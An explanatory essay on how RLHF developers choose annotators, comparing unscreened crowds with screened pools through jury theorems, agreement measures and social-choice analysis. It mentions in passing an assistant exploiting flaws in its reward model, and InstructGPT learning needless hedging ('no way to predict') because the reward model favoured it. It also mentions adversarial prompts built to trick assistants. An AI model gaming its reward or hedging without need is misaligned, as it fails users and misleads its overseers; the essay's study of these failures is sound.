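# Crowds or Screened Annotators: Who Should Supply the Feedback That Trains AI Assistants

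## How people's judgements train an assistant, and two ways of choosing the people

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn part of their behaviour from people who read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. These people are annotators (also called labelers, raters or crowdworkers), and each pick is a comparison. Developers collect tens of thousands of comparisons and have to decide whose picks to use.

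A developer can use a loosely selected pool of many annotators, with little or no testing of their labels, and hope that their number and variety make up for individual mistakes. Or the developer can use a screened pool, admitting and keeping only people who pass tests, usually of how well their labels agree with the developer's own. Two papers from 2022, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, took different approaches.

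### From comparisons to behaviour

Training starts from a base model, which has only learned to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, named George W. Bush, then continued with text about an executive order, an online gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and related training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

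The standard recipe for getting from one to the other comes from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Annotators write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the base model to imitate them.
2. The resulting model produces several answers to each prompt in a larger set. Annotators rank them, and the developer uses the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. (Anthropic's papers say preference model.)
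3. The assistant writes answers to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the step 1 model limits how far the assistant can exploit flaws in the reward model.

Ranking saves labour. OpenAI's annotators saw between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons.

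In step 3 the reward model scores the answers instead of human annotators, and its scores reflect the annotators' habits as well as their judgement. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model had learned to score hedging highly.

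RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert places it between training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. A popular variant, direct preference optimization, drops the reward model and trains the assistant straight on the comparisons. In some projects an AI model makes the comparisons, but projects that use people still have to choose which people.

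### How a pick becomes a score

Annotators supply picks, and the reward model has to output scores. The usual link between the two is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Suppose a user writes that they have a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. Answer A is warm and reassuring, answer B is blunt, and the reward model scores them 2 and 1. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that annotators will choose the warm answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 would mean 50%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result.

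Fitting the reward model reverses this calculation, working from annotators' choices to scores. For each comparison, the training procedure computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. With a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picks the warm answer and 1.31 if they pick the blunt one. The procedure then adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty. If 100 annotators judged this pair and 73 chose the warm answer, the best gap would be the logarithm of 73/27, or about 1.

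In practice, few pairs get 100 judgements. At OpenAI, most comparisons came from one annotator because of cost, so the reward model has to average judgements across similar prompts. This can work quite well. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared reward models' predicted probabilities with annotators' actual picks. The probabilities were very accurate for models trained only on helpfulness comparisons, and slightly too close to 50% for models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness. They also found that the scores became unreliable once training pushed the assistant toward much higher scores.

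The formula cannot distinguish mistakes from real differences in preference, which matters for the choice of annotators. A split of 73 to 27 gives a gap of 1 whether all 100 people prefer the warm answer and 27 of them misread the screen, or 27 of them really do want to be told to stop overthinking it. Because step 3 pushes the assistant toward whatever scores higher, those 27 mostly get warm answers, rather than blunt ones 27% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes more generally that pooling many people's comparisons yields one score that depends on how the developer sampled the people and combined their answers, not a neutral "human preference". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, likewise treats the formula as a local approximation and does not take it to mean that human values fit on a single scale.

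### Noise and disagreement

Label noise consists of labels that differ from what the same person would choose with care, because of slips, haste or guessing. For example, a shopper who grabs decaffeinated coffee by mistake would take the regular kind if asked again. Genuine disagreement among annotators means that their labels differ because they want different things or hold different values. If two shoppers buy different coffee because one of them wants to sleep tonight, asking them again changes nothing.

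More labels, or more careful ones, reduce noise. They do nothing to genuine disagreement except measure it more precisely.

Some methods try to allow for unreliable annotators. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that multiplies the score gap by a reliability number for each annotator. With a gap of 1, an annotator with reliability 3 picks the better answer 95% of the time, and one with reliability 0.5 only 62% of the time. But this version assumes that everyone has the same underlying preferences, so it gives a careful annotator with unusual tastes a low reliability number, as if they were careless.

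The distinction between the two is also less clear than the coffee example suggests. Kaufmann and colleagues review psychological research which found that people's answers change with fatigue and with the wording and order of questions, and that people often form a preference while answering. For some comparisons, people may have no settled preference that more care would reveal.

Most annotators also share some mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but the crowdworkers still often preferred answers with broken web links. Because people who share a mistake agree with one another, hiring more people like them only makes the mistake look better supported.

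### What agreement rates measure

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same answer. Guessing produces some agreement, so the baseline is above zero. Two people who guess at random will agree, on average, on 50% of comparisons between two answers and 25% of comparisons where they pick the best of four.

Kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that agreement could exceed chance:

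kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect agreement. For 63% agreement on two-way comparisons, kappa is (0.63 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.26. The table also gives kappa for two other agreement rates. All three rates come from the OpenAI and Anthropic papers, but the 63% is agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, while the other two are agreement between annotators.

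| Agreement rate | Kappa if there are two options | Kappa if there are four options |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 73% | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 77% | 0.54 | 0.69 |

These figures assume that guessers choose each option equally often. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, calls this version S. The more common Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from how often each annotator actually chose each option. For two-way comparisons, the two measures should give similar results as long as good answers are equally likely to appear on the left or right of the screen.

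*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats the customary view that kappa above 0.6 is acceptable and above 0.8 is strong. By that standard, none of the three rates is acceptable for two-way comparisons, but the two higher rates would be acceptable for four-way comparisons. James cautions that such thresholds are not universally accepted, and they should not carry much weight here.

Kappa can mislead too, especially when one label is rare. Suppose two annotators each flag 5 of 100 answers as harmful, but have only one flagged answer in common. They agree on 92 of the 100, yet chance agreement by Cohen's method is 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.16. The 92% is the better description if you care about the harmless answers, and the 0.16 is better if you care about the harmful ones. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that nobody observes "chance" agreement directly; it follows from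 a model of how people would have labelled without any real agreement.

Agreement also depends on the questions. When Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers review each other's conversations, those who raised difficult topics more often tended to get lower agreement scores, because the choice between answers was harder. A developer who ranked annotators by agreement would have ranked these people lower.

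Neither number distinguishes noise from real differences of opinion. A kappa of 0.26 could come from distracted people with the same tastes or from attentive people with different ones. James lists vague instructions, too little training and the subjectivity of the task as possible causes of low agreement. Telling noise from differences of opinion requires another test, such as giving the same person the same comparison twice. If their answers differ, the inconsistency is at least partly noise.

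### Diverse and representative pools

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes "diverse" from "representative", though people often use the words interchangeably. A pool is diverse if it contains a wide range of relevantly different people, and representative if its make-up matches that of a stated population.

A town that wants ten residents to try out a new library could choose a representative group or a diverse one. If one resident in a hundred uses a wheelchair, a representative group of ten will usually include no wheelchair users, and nobody will notice that the lift is too narrow. A diverse group would include one on purpose, perhaps along with a blind resident and a parent with a pram. But the diverse group is the wrong one to ask whether residents would rather have longer opening hours or more books, because it gives small groups far more than their share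 of the vote.

A large group of annotators is not necessarily diverse or representative. Ten thousand annotators from one website in one country may be less diverse than fifty carefully chosen people, and they represent only the users of that website.

### The two statements of 2022

At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues used a loosely selected pool of crowdworkers. They did not filter the workers by level of agreement, and they largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that "data diversity" and the "wisdom of the crowd" (the idea that many people's errors cancel out) would bring a return on investment comparable to that of a smaller dataset that was "more intensively validated and filtered".

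That claim is modest, because the money could be about as well spent even if each label were worse. "Data diversity" can cover the range of conversations as well as the range of people, which matters because roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues did not build the smaller, heavily checked dataset for comparison, so they could report that they got their results without sophisticated quality controls, but not what such controls would have added.

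OpenAI's paper gives several caveats about whom the model is aligned to, including that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The researchers wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. They also tested applicants partly on how well they agreed with the researchers' own labels, with a soft cutoff at 75%. Ouyang and colleagues also name the preferences of the annotators and of OpenAI's customers as influences, and say they are not claiming that any of these groups is the right source.

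The two papers therefore address slightly different questions. Anthropic hopes that unscreened labels are good enough for their price, which an experiment could settle. OpenAI's statement is about whose preferences the labels express. An experiment can show how much that affects the model, but not whose preferences should count. Coyne thinks the annotators serve different purposes, with OpenAI's extending the designers' judgement and Anthropic's supplying independent evidence.

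### The choices inside "selection"

It's easy to talk as if a developer simply picks a crowd or a screened team. In fact there are at least five decisions, and a developer can make each of them separately:

- Recruiting: on which platforms, in which countries and languages, at what pay, and how many people. This limits the range of views before anyone sits a test.
- Testing: what applicants have to show. It might be attention, writing ability, knowledge of a subject, or agreement with gold labels, which are labels that the developer or an expert has set in advance.
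- Instructing: detailed guidelines pull annotators toward the developer's view even if nobody has screened them, while "choose the more helpful answer" leaves most of the judgement to them.
- Removing people: a developer may drop annotators partway through for obvious carelessness, or for giving too many unexpected answers.
- Combining labels: with several labels per comparison, a majority vote turns a split of 73 to 27 into a plain win for A, while keeping the shares preserves the split.

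The difference between noise and disagreement causes the most trouble when developers test annotators. If one answer gives Canberra as the capital of Australia and the other gives Sydney, a gold label will catch people who aren't paying attention or don't know. If the gold label marks a warm answer as better than a blunt one, the test will also remove attentive people who like bluntness. Agreement among the remaining annotators will probably rise in both cases, so the developer can't tell from the rise alone which kind of person has left.

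## What the mathematics of crowds says about unscreened annotators

A crowd's mistakes can cancel out, and mathematicians have studied when this happens for more than two centuries. The question must have a right answer, judges must tend to choose it, and they must not all tend to make the same mistakes. Asking whether Canberra or Sydney is Australia's capital meets these conditions well, but asking whether a warm or a blunt answer is better may not meet them at all.

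### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, proved the best-known result about majority votes. He assumed that:

- One of two options is correct, whatever the judges decide.
- Every judge has the same probability of choosing it, and that probability is above one half.
- The judges err independently, so one judge's mistake makes nobody else's more or less likely.

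Under these assumptions, the larger an odd-numbered group is, the more likely its majority is to be right, with the probability approaching 100%. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares the judges' votes to repeated tosses of a coin biased toward the truth.

Suppose five annotators independently judge the same pair of answers, and each is right 63% of the time. All five are right with probability 9.9%, exactly four with probability 29.1% and exactly three with probability 34.2%. A majority vote is therefore right about 73% of the time, which matches a single annotator with 73% accuracy but requires five times as many labels.

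In larger groups, it takes slightly fewer unscreened annotators to replace each screened one. Seven screened annotators who are each right 73% of the time reach about 91% accuracy by majority vote. Matching them takes about 25 unscreened annotators at 63%, or 3.6 for each screened one. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore want unscreened labels to cost less than a fifth of the screened price in the smaller groups, and less than about 28% of it in the larger ones.

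The 63% and 73% figures match the agreement rates in the Anthropic and OpenAI papers, but how often annotators agree is different from how often they are right. Two independent judges who are each right 84% of the time agree on 73% of two-way comparisons, since both are right on 71% and both are wrong on 3% (figures are rounded). If OpenAI's annotators made independent errors and the comparisons had right answers, each annotator may have been right more often than they agreed.

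Real annotators also differ in skill, which *Jury Theorems* calls the main threat to the idea that larger groups do better. If two judges who are right 60% of the time join one who is right 90% of the time, the majority of the three is right only 79% of the time. If two judges at 63% join one at 73%, tripling the number of labels raises accuracy to just 73.7%.

Weighted votes solve this in principle. The best weight for an independent judge who is right with probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The 90% judge gets a weight of 2.2 and each 60% judge gets 0.4, so the 90% judge always decides. But setting the weights is a softer form of screening, because the developer has to estimate how often each annotator is right, using gold labels or a statistical model of their reliability.

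### Averaging guesses

Some projects ask for ratings instead of picks, and then the developer can average the numbers. The diversity prediction theorem describes how accurate the average will be:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the guesses

Scott Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, illustrated this with seven experts' forecasts of the first dozen or so picks in the 2005 American football draft. The experts' squared errors averaged 137.3, and the variance of their forecasts was 102.9. The average of their forecasts had a squared error of 34.4, well below the best expert's 75.

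The equation holds for any set of guesses, independent or not. If three annotators give ratings of 4, 7 and 10 to an answer that deserves a 6, their squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7. The variance of their ratings is 6. Their average rating is 7, so the crowd's squared error is 1, which equals the average squared error minus the variance.

A developer who adds diversity won't necessarily reduce the crowd's error, even if, as Page concluded, diversity matters just as much as individual accuracy. If the three annotators spread out to 1, 7 and 13, the variance rises from 6 to 24, the average individual error rises from 7 to 25, and the crowd's error is still 1. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, makes this criticism and gives an example in which the variance more than triples and the crowd's squared error grows about fortyfold.

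Screening can fail in the same way. If the developer dismisses the annotators who said 4 and 10, the average individual error falls from 7 to 1, but the variance also falls from 6 to 0, so the crowd's error stays at 1. A screen improves the crowd's average answer only if it reduces the average individual error by more than it reduces variance, and a test of agreement with gold labels will usually reduce both.

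### Can diversity beat ability?

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a stronger claim for diversity in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They found that a random team from a varied pool of capable problem solvers did better than a team of the best individual performers. Page later listed four conditions for this result. The problem must be hard, everyone in the pool must have some skill at it, every imperfect solution must be one that someone can improve, and the teams must be reasonably large and come from a large pool.

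The evidence came mainly from a simulation, which Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). It uses a loop of 2,000 points, each with a random height from 1 to 100. Each problem solver has three step lengths, such as 4, 12 and 5, and moves forward by one of them whenever that leads to a higher point. Nine solvers take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck. Over 1,000 loops, teams of the nine best individuals reached an average height of 92.53, while random teams averaged 94.82. The best individuals tended to share step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places.

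Hong and Page also offered a theorem. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and the simulation. She showed that the theorem was false as stated, because it needed a further condition that no two solutions are equally good. With that condition added, she argued, it was trivial. Its assumptions guarantee that every solver working alone sometimes fails, that all of them together never do, and that extra copies of one solver add nothing. The "best" team in the theorem is many copies of the single best solver, so it is bound to lose to a team that contains everyone.

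Thompson also reproduced Hong and Page's simulation, but thought it showed the benefits of randomness. The teams she built to be as diverse as possible by their measure did worse than the median random team.

Grim and colleagues defend the simulation, noting that the missing condition is easy to add and that some kinds of diverse team do regularly beat random ones. But they object that its "best" performers are merely lucky, since the heights are random and a solver who does well on one loop has no advantage on the next. When they made neighbouring heights similar, skill carried over from one problem to another, and teams of experts usually beat more diverse teams. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which also replicated the models, concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models can't reliably show when.

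I wouldn't base a hiring policy for annotators on either side of this dispute. In Hong and Page's model, solvers build on one another's progress and can all recognize an improvement. Annotators who compare answers usually work alone, and it's unclear whether they can recognize the better one. The model better fits people who write prompts or look for ways to make an assistant misbehave, because one person with an unusual approach can find something everyone else missed.

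### What happens with one label per comparison

When each comparison has a single label, as most of OpenAI's did, the reward model has to do the averaging. For example, 100 users might each write, in their own words, that they are panicking about a presentation. Each gets a warm answer and a blunt one, and one annotator judges each pair. If nothing in the prompts predicts who will prefer which answer, the reward model will learn roughly the same score gap between the warm and blunt answers for all 100 pairs.

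In training, each warm pick raises that gap in proportion to the probability the model gave the blunt answer, and each blunt pick lowers it in proportion to the probability the model gave the warm one. With 73 warm picks and 27 blunt ones, the increases and decreases balance when the model predicts warm 73% of the time, because 73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73. A hundred labels on similar pairs therefore have much the same effect as a hundred labels on one pair, and they cover more situations.

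Random slips have a predictable effect on this average. Say that careful annotators would choose the warm answer with probability q, and that a share e of labels come out reversed for reasons unrelated to the answers. The share of labels for the warm answer is then:

observed share = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = q(1 − 2e) + e

If q is 73% and e is 0.2, the observed share is 63.8%. As long as e is below one half, an answer that most careful annotators prefer will still get most of the labels if there are enough of them. *ROPO* (2024) proves that direct preference optimization learns these diluted probabilities.

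The price is more data. Flipping shrinks the distance from 50% by a factor of 1 − 2e, while sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of labels. Close calls therefore need about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels:

| Share of labels flipped | How a true 73% appears | Labels needed for close calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 1× |
| 0.05 | 71% | 1.2× |
| 0.1 | 68% | 1.6× |
| 0.2 | 64% | 2.8× |
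| 0.3 | 59% | 6.3× |
| 0.4 | 55% | 25× |

For example, if careful annotators split 55 to 45, the majority of about 270 clean labels will be right 95% of the time. If a fifth of the labels are flipped, the split shrinks to 53 to 47, and the same reliability takes about 750 labels.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real annotation noise between 0.05 and 0.2. If that's right, random slips raise the number of labels needed by a factor of 1.2 to 2.8, and a developer can reasonably choose to pay for the extra labels instead of screening annotators. Beyond 0.3 the number of labels needed rises steeply, and at 0.5 the labels carry no information.

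Noise also makes strong preferences look weaker. With a fifth of the labels flipped, an answer that every careful annotator would reject still gets 20% of the picks, so the score gap for that pair comes out at about 1.4, however terrible the answer is. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) studies a way to correct for this. For each comparison, the training procedure computes the penalty for the label as given and the penalty for the reverse label, then combines them:

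corrected penalty = [(1 − e) × penalty as labelled − e × penalty if reversed] / (1 − 2e)

On average, this cancels the effect of the flipped labels. It doesn't recover the lost information, so the developer still needs the extra data. The developer also has to estimate e, typically by trying several values and checking which works best on held-out data. A gentler alternative in *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) adds the two penalties, weighted by 1 − e and e, to keep the model from becoming too confident in any one label.

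Some noise comes from the form of the question, because an annotator who has to choose between two answers that seem equally good can only pick at random. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* lets annotators choose options such as "slightly better" or "tied", and finds that finer grades and a certain proportion of ties improve the reward model. Its theory assumes that the crowd's labels are right on average, which it justifies by the wisdom of the crowd. So a developer can't cite the result as evidence that a particular crowd's labels meet that assumption.

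### When annotators make the same mistakes

Randomly flipped labels are the easiest errors to deal with, because they don't depend on the answers. If a confident tone misleads many annotators, their errors are correlated, and averaging removes much less of the error.

In lecture slides, Page breaks down the expected squared error of a crowd of n people:

expected crowd error = bias² + variance/n + ((n − 1)/n) × covariance

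Bias is the error that remains in the average guess however many people contribute, and a larger crowd does nothing to it. The variance term shrinks as the crowd grows. The covariance term, which measures how far people's errors move together, does not. If every pair of judges has the same correlation r, the last two terms together equal the variance divided by:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

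With 100 judges and r = 0.2, the effective number is 100/20.8, or about five. A thousand judges also count as about five, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. If the developer instead finds 100 judges whose errors correlate at only 0.05, they count as about 17. This is a reason to recruit different kinds of people rather than more people of the same kind.

Annotators' errors can correlate even if the annotators never talk to one another. *Jury Theorems* lists shared evidence, shared ways of thinking and shared working conditions as common causes. Annotators on one project read the same answers under the same instructions, often on the same website, so some correlation is hard to avoid.

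Correlation can also hide cases in which most people are wrong. Suppose that on three quarters of comparisons each annotator is right 76% of the time, but on the other quarter the worse answer is so persuasive that each is right only 24% of the time. Overall, each annotator is right 63% of the time, just as in the first Condorcet example. But the majority behaves very differently:

| Annotators per comparison | All errors independent | A quarter of comparisons misleading | The misleading quarter alone |
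|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% | 24% |
| 5 | 73% | 70% | 9% |
| 25 | 91% | 75% | under 1% |
| 101 | over 99% | 75% | practically 0% |

Adding annotators raises accuracy on ordinary comparisons and lowers it on misleading ones. Total accuracy levels off at 75%, the share of comparisons on which people tend to choose correctly. The correlation here is about 0.22, so even with a moderate correlation, there can be a large block of comparisons that the crowd gets wrong almost every time.

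Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a jury theorem for situations like this. Instead of assuming that judges always beat chance, they make the weaker assumption that, across questions, judges' accuracy is above 50% by any given amount at least as often as it is below 50% by that amount. They conclude that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". That seems a fair description of what a developer can hope for on factual questions, although it applies to all the questions taken together and gives no protection on the misleading ones.

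Agreement rates wouldn't expose the problem. In this example, two annotators agree on the same share of ordinary and misleading comparisons, about 64%. If they were instead right 63% of the time on every comparison and erred independently, they would agree on only 53%, so the pool with the shared blind spot looks better by this measure.

Gold labels can expose an error that annotators share, but only if the person who sets the labels doesn't make the same error. A developer who clicks every link before setting the gold label will catch annotators who reward responses with broken links. But if confident prose misleads the developer too, they will reject the few annotators who judged the response correctly.

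### When annotators want different things

If 60 of 100 attentive annotators prefer warm answers and 40 prefer blunt ones, their disagreement contains no error to remove.

As with the earlier split of 73 to 27, training pushes the assistant toward the warm answer for everyone. Majority labels hide the split even before training. With five annotators per comparison, the warm answer wins 68% of majority votes, and with 101 it wins about 98%. The larger crowd only identifies more reliably what the 60 who prefer the warm answer want, although the pattern resembles Condorcet's theorem. *Jury Theorems* notes that judgements of taste may have no correct answer, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

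Screening by agreement makes things worse for the 40 who like blunt answers. A rule that drops anyone who agrees with colleagues less than half the time would remove all of them, because each agrees with only 39 of 99 colleagues (39%). It would keep everyone who likes warm answers, since each of them agrees with 59 of 99 (60%). Agreement in the pool would rise from 52% to 100%, although nobody would have become more careful.

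This example is extreme because taste decides every comparison. If taste decided only some comparisons and everyone agreed on the rest, the minority would fall below the 50% line only when taste decided more than five sixths of all comparisons. But a rule that dropped the 40% of annotators with the lowest agreement would remove the same people even if taste decided one comparison in twenty, as long as nobody made slips.

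With more than two answers, the outcome is less obvious. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines how standard reward models handle "hidden context", which is anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't in the model's data, such as who the annotator is. The paper proves that if annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, the model ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of beating the others.

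The example could also include a mixed answer, with one kind sentence followed by a practical plan. The 60 would rank the warm answer first, then the mixed one, then the blunt one. The 40, who can't stand being soothed, would rank the mixed answer first, then the blunt one, then the warm one.

| Answer | Beats warm | Beats mixed | Beats blunt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
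| Mixed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Blunt | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The mixed answer wins, even though 60% of annotators prefer the warm one to it. Many people would call that a good compromise, but the result depends on the blunt answer being among the options. The developer's choice of which answers to compare can therefore affect whose preferences prevail.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60 pretended to prefer blunt answers to mixed ones, the mixed answer's average would fall to 40% and the warm answer would win. A crowdworker paid by the comparison may not bother to lie, but people who care about how an assistant treats some political question might.

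Borda count can also let a mild majority preference override a minority's serious need. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot that learns from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If, for example, 80% of customers have high incomes and each lose 1 point of value from reading about the grant, while the other 20% each gain 10 points, mentioning it adds an average of 1.2 points per customer. Yet 80% of the picks go against it.

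The researchers proved that no method can reliably fix this from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A comparison records which answer someone prefers, but not how much it matters to them. They also proved that standard training does rank answers by their average value if the hidden differences act like random noise of the same kind on every answer. So a reward model can handle a crowd whose members vary haphazardly, but may go wrong when particular groups care about particular answers.

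A developer can at least look for such differences. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one, with a wide range where annotators' picks conflict. They tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, some from annotators judging helpfulness and some from annotators judging harmlessness, without labeling which were which. In one version, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness data alone and 77% for harmlessness data alone, but 53% for the mixture. The lower figure for the mixture showed that the models could detect the conflict without those labels.

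The researchers then scored each answer near the bottom of its range, which penalizes answers that some annotators would strongly reject. On prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model trained on the mixture rated the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the best version that used this cautious scoring. On ordinary helpfulness comparisons, the cautious version was 66% accurate and the standard model 68%. That loss of accuracy is small, but the hidden difference in this test was between two sets of instructions, which is probably easier to detect than a minority of annotators with unusual tastes.

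## Whether annotators speak for the designers, for the facts or for the public

If 60 annotators prefer warm answers and 40 prefer blunt ones, the developer could count all 100, dismiss the 40 or ask someone else. The right choice depends on why the developer asked these people. Coyne, of the University of Toronto, argues that annotators can have three roles, and that developers rarely say which one they intend.

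### Three roles

The roles differ in what a designer should do after disagreeing with the annotators.

In the role Coyne calls extension, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers don't have time to judge themselves. A designer who thinks a label is wrong can change it, as an editor corrects an assistant who has misapplied the house style.

In the evidence role, annotators know or notice things that the designers don't. A designer who disagrees with a label should treat it as a reason to think again. The evidence may concern a fact, such as whether a claim is true, or a community's views, such as whether most people find a word offensive.

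In the authority role, annotators have the standing to decide. A designer who disagrees should still accept their decisions, as losing voters accept an election result. A single person hired online has no such standing. Coyne thinks a group can acquire it if the developer chooses its members at random or to represent the population, and commits to following their decisions. The group would then have authority over the company that hired it, which Coyne compares to governments setting up independent agencies and leaving them to decide.

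### Whom to choose and how to test them

| Role | Whom to choose | Is agreement a fair test? | Majority or proportions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Yes | Majority |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Yes, within limits | Usually majority |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | No | Proportions |
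| Authority | A random or representative sample of the public | No | Whichever is fairer |

Under extension, annotators speak for the designers. They are all trying to match the designers' judgment, so the developer can treat disagreement among them as noise. A narrow pool of annotators is not a problem in this case, and Coyne would even expect them to resemble the designers.

On factual questions, majority labels make sense when Condorcet's conditions roughly hold, and gold labels are a fair test if the designers have checked them against a reliable source.

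A community's disagreement is part of what the developer is trying to find out, so majority labels and agreement tests would both discard information.

Coyne leaves the last case open. Majority rule is the usual way to settle disputes, and people have more reason to accept it when there are many votes and they win some of them. Annotators who are in the minority on every question about tone never win, so they have less reason to accept it.

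### Mixtures that defeat themselves

Suppose a developer recruits 500 people at random to represent the public, then drops everyone who agrees with the designers on fewer than 75% of test comparisons. Those who remain might still match the population in age and region, but they were kept because they agree with the designers. Coyne considers it flatly inconsistent to combine authority, where annotators speak for the public, with extension, where they speak for the designers. Training annotators on the designers' worked examples, or overruling them when they deviate, also undermines their independence.

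Extension and evidence usually conflict too, since annotators can't follow both the designers' opinion and the facts when the two differ. They don't conflict if the designers only want to get the facts right, or to reflect what the community thinks. A company that wants correct medical answers should hire people who know medicine, even if they are bad at guessing what the company believes.

Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts people have reason to accept both because they tend to be correct and because jurors are chosen by lot.

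Vague instructions can produce feedback based on a mixture of standards that nobody intended. If a developer asks which answer is less harmful, one annotator may guess at company policy, another may consult their own conscience and a third may consider what their neighbours would say. Coyne suggests that this partly explains low agreement rates. A developer could check by giving similar groups the same comparisons with different instructions, and Coyne calls for such research.

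A company might also mislead the public by advertising that it followed a representative panel when its designers kept most of the control. If the assistant then caused harm, the panel would seem to share responsibility for what were really the designers' choices.

### How the 2022 projects fit

Coyne classifies OpenAI's project as extension because it aimed to match the researchers' own preferences, but finds two inconsistencies. Applicants had to assess their own ability to recognize sensitive speech about different groups, which suggests that OpenAI wanted their independent knowledge. OpenAI also asked for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answers in its instructions without making clear whose standard applied.

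The self-assessment seems a smaller problem than Coyne suggests, and it is easier to excuse than the vague instruction. Designers who want to avoid insulting a group they know little about have good reason to hire people who know more, which fits Coyne's exception for designers who want to track something outside themselves.

Coyne classifies Anthropic's project as evidence, because it relied on the crowdworkers' own judgement. Coyne thinks a Slack channel for discussing hard cases was inconsistent with this, because it would have mixed the researchers' judgement with the workers'. But the purposes Bai and colleagues give for the channel are checking that pay was fair and letting workers report problems. When workers reported that some models responded slowly, for example, Anthropic raised their pay. Conversations like that wouldn't have compromised the workers' independence.

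The way Anthropic chose people raises a more serious doubt about the label. It looked at its most prolific workers and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. Bai and colleagues conjectured that people who wrote well and had more interesting discussions would also be better judges of the answers, which supports Coyne's reading. They also admit that checking workers' writing was simpler than checking their judgements. Workers wrote the messages to the assistant as well as picking between its answers, so a lively writer would have been worth hiring for the variety of conversations, even with no better judgement than anyone else.

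The picks are weak evidence about facts, because Bai and colleagues didn't expect much fact-checking and warned that annotators would stop penalizing errors once the errors became subtle enough. Most of the picks came from a small group in the United States, so they are also weak evidence of what the public thinks. But on the helpfulness task, workers asked for help themselves and then chose which answer to continue with, so each pick is first-hand evidence of what one user wanted. Coyne's label is a better description of how Anthropic used the picks than of how it chose the workers.

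### The case for asking the public

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, consider everyone an AI system will affect. Since a developer usually can't ask them all, it could select a representative group using methods developed for citizens' assemblies, or let people elect representatives. The researchers expect the result to be fairer, more accurate on factual questions and more widely accepted.

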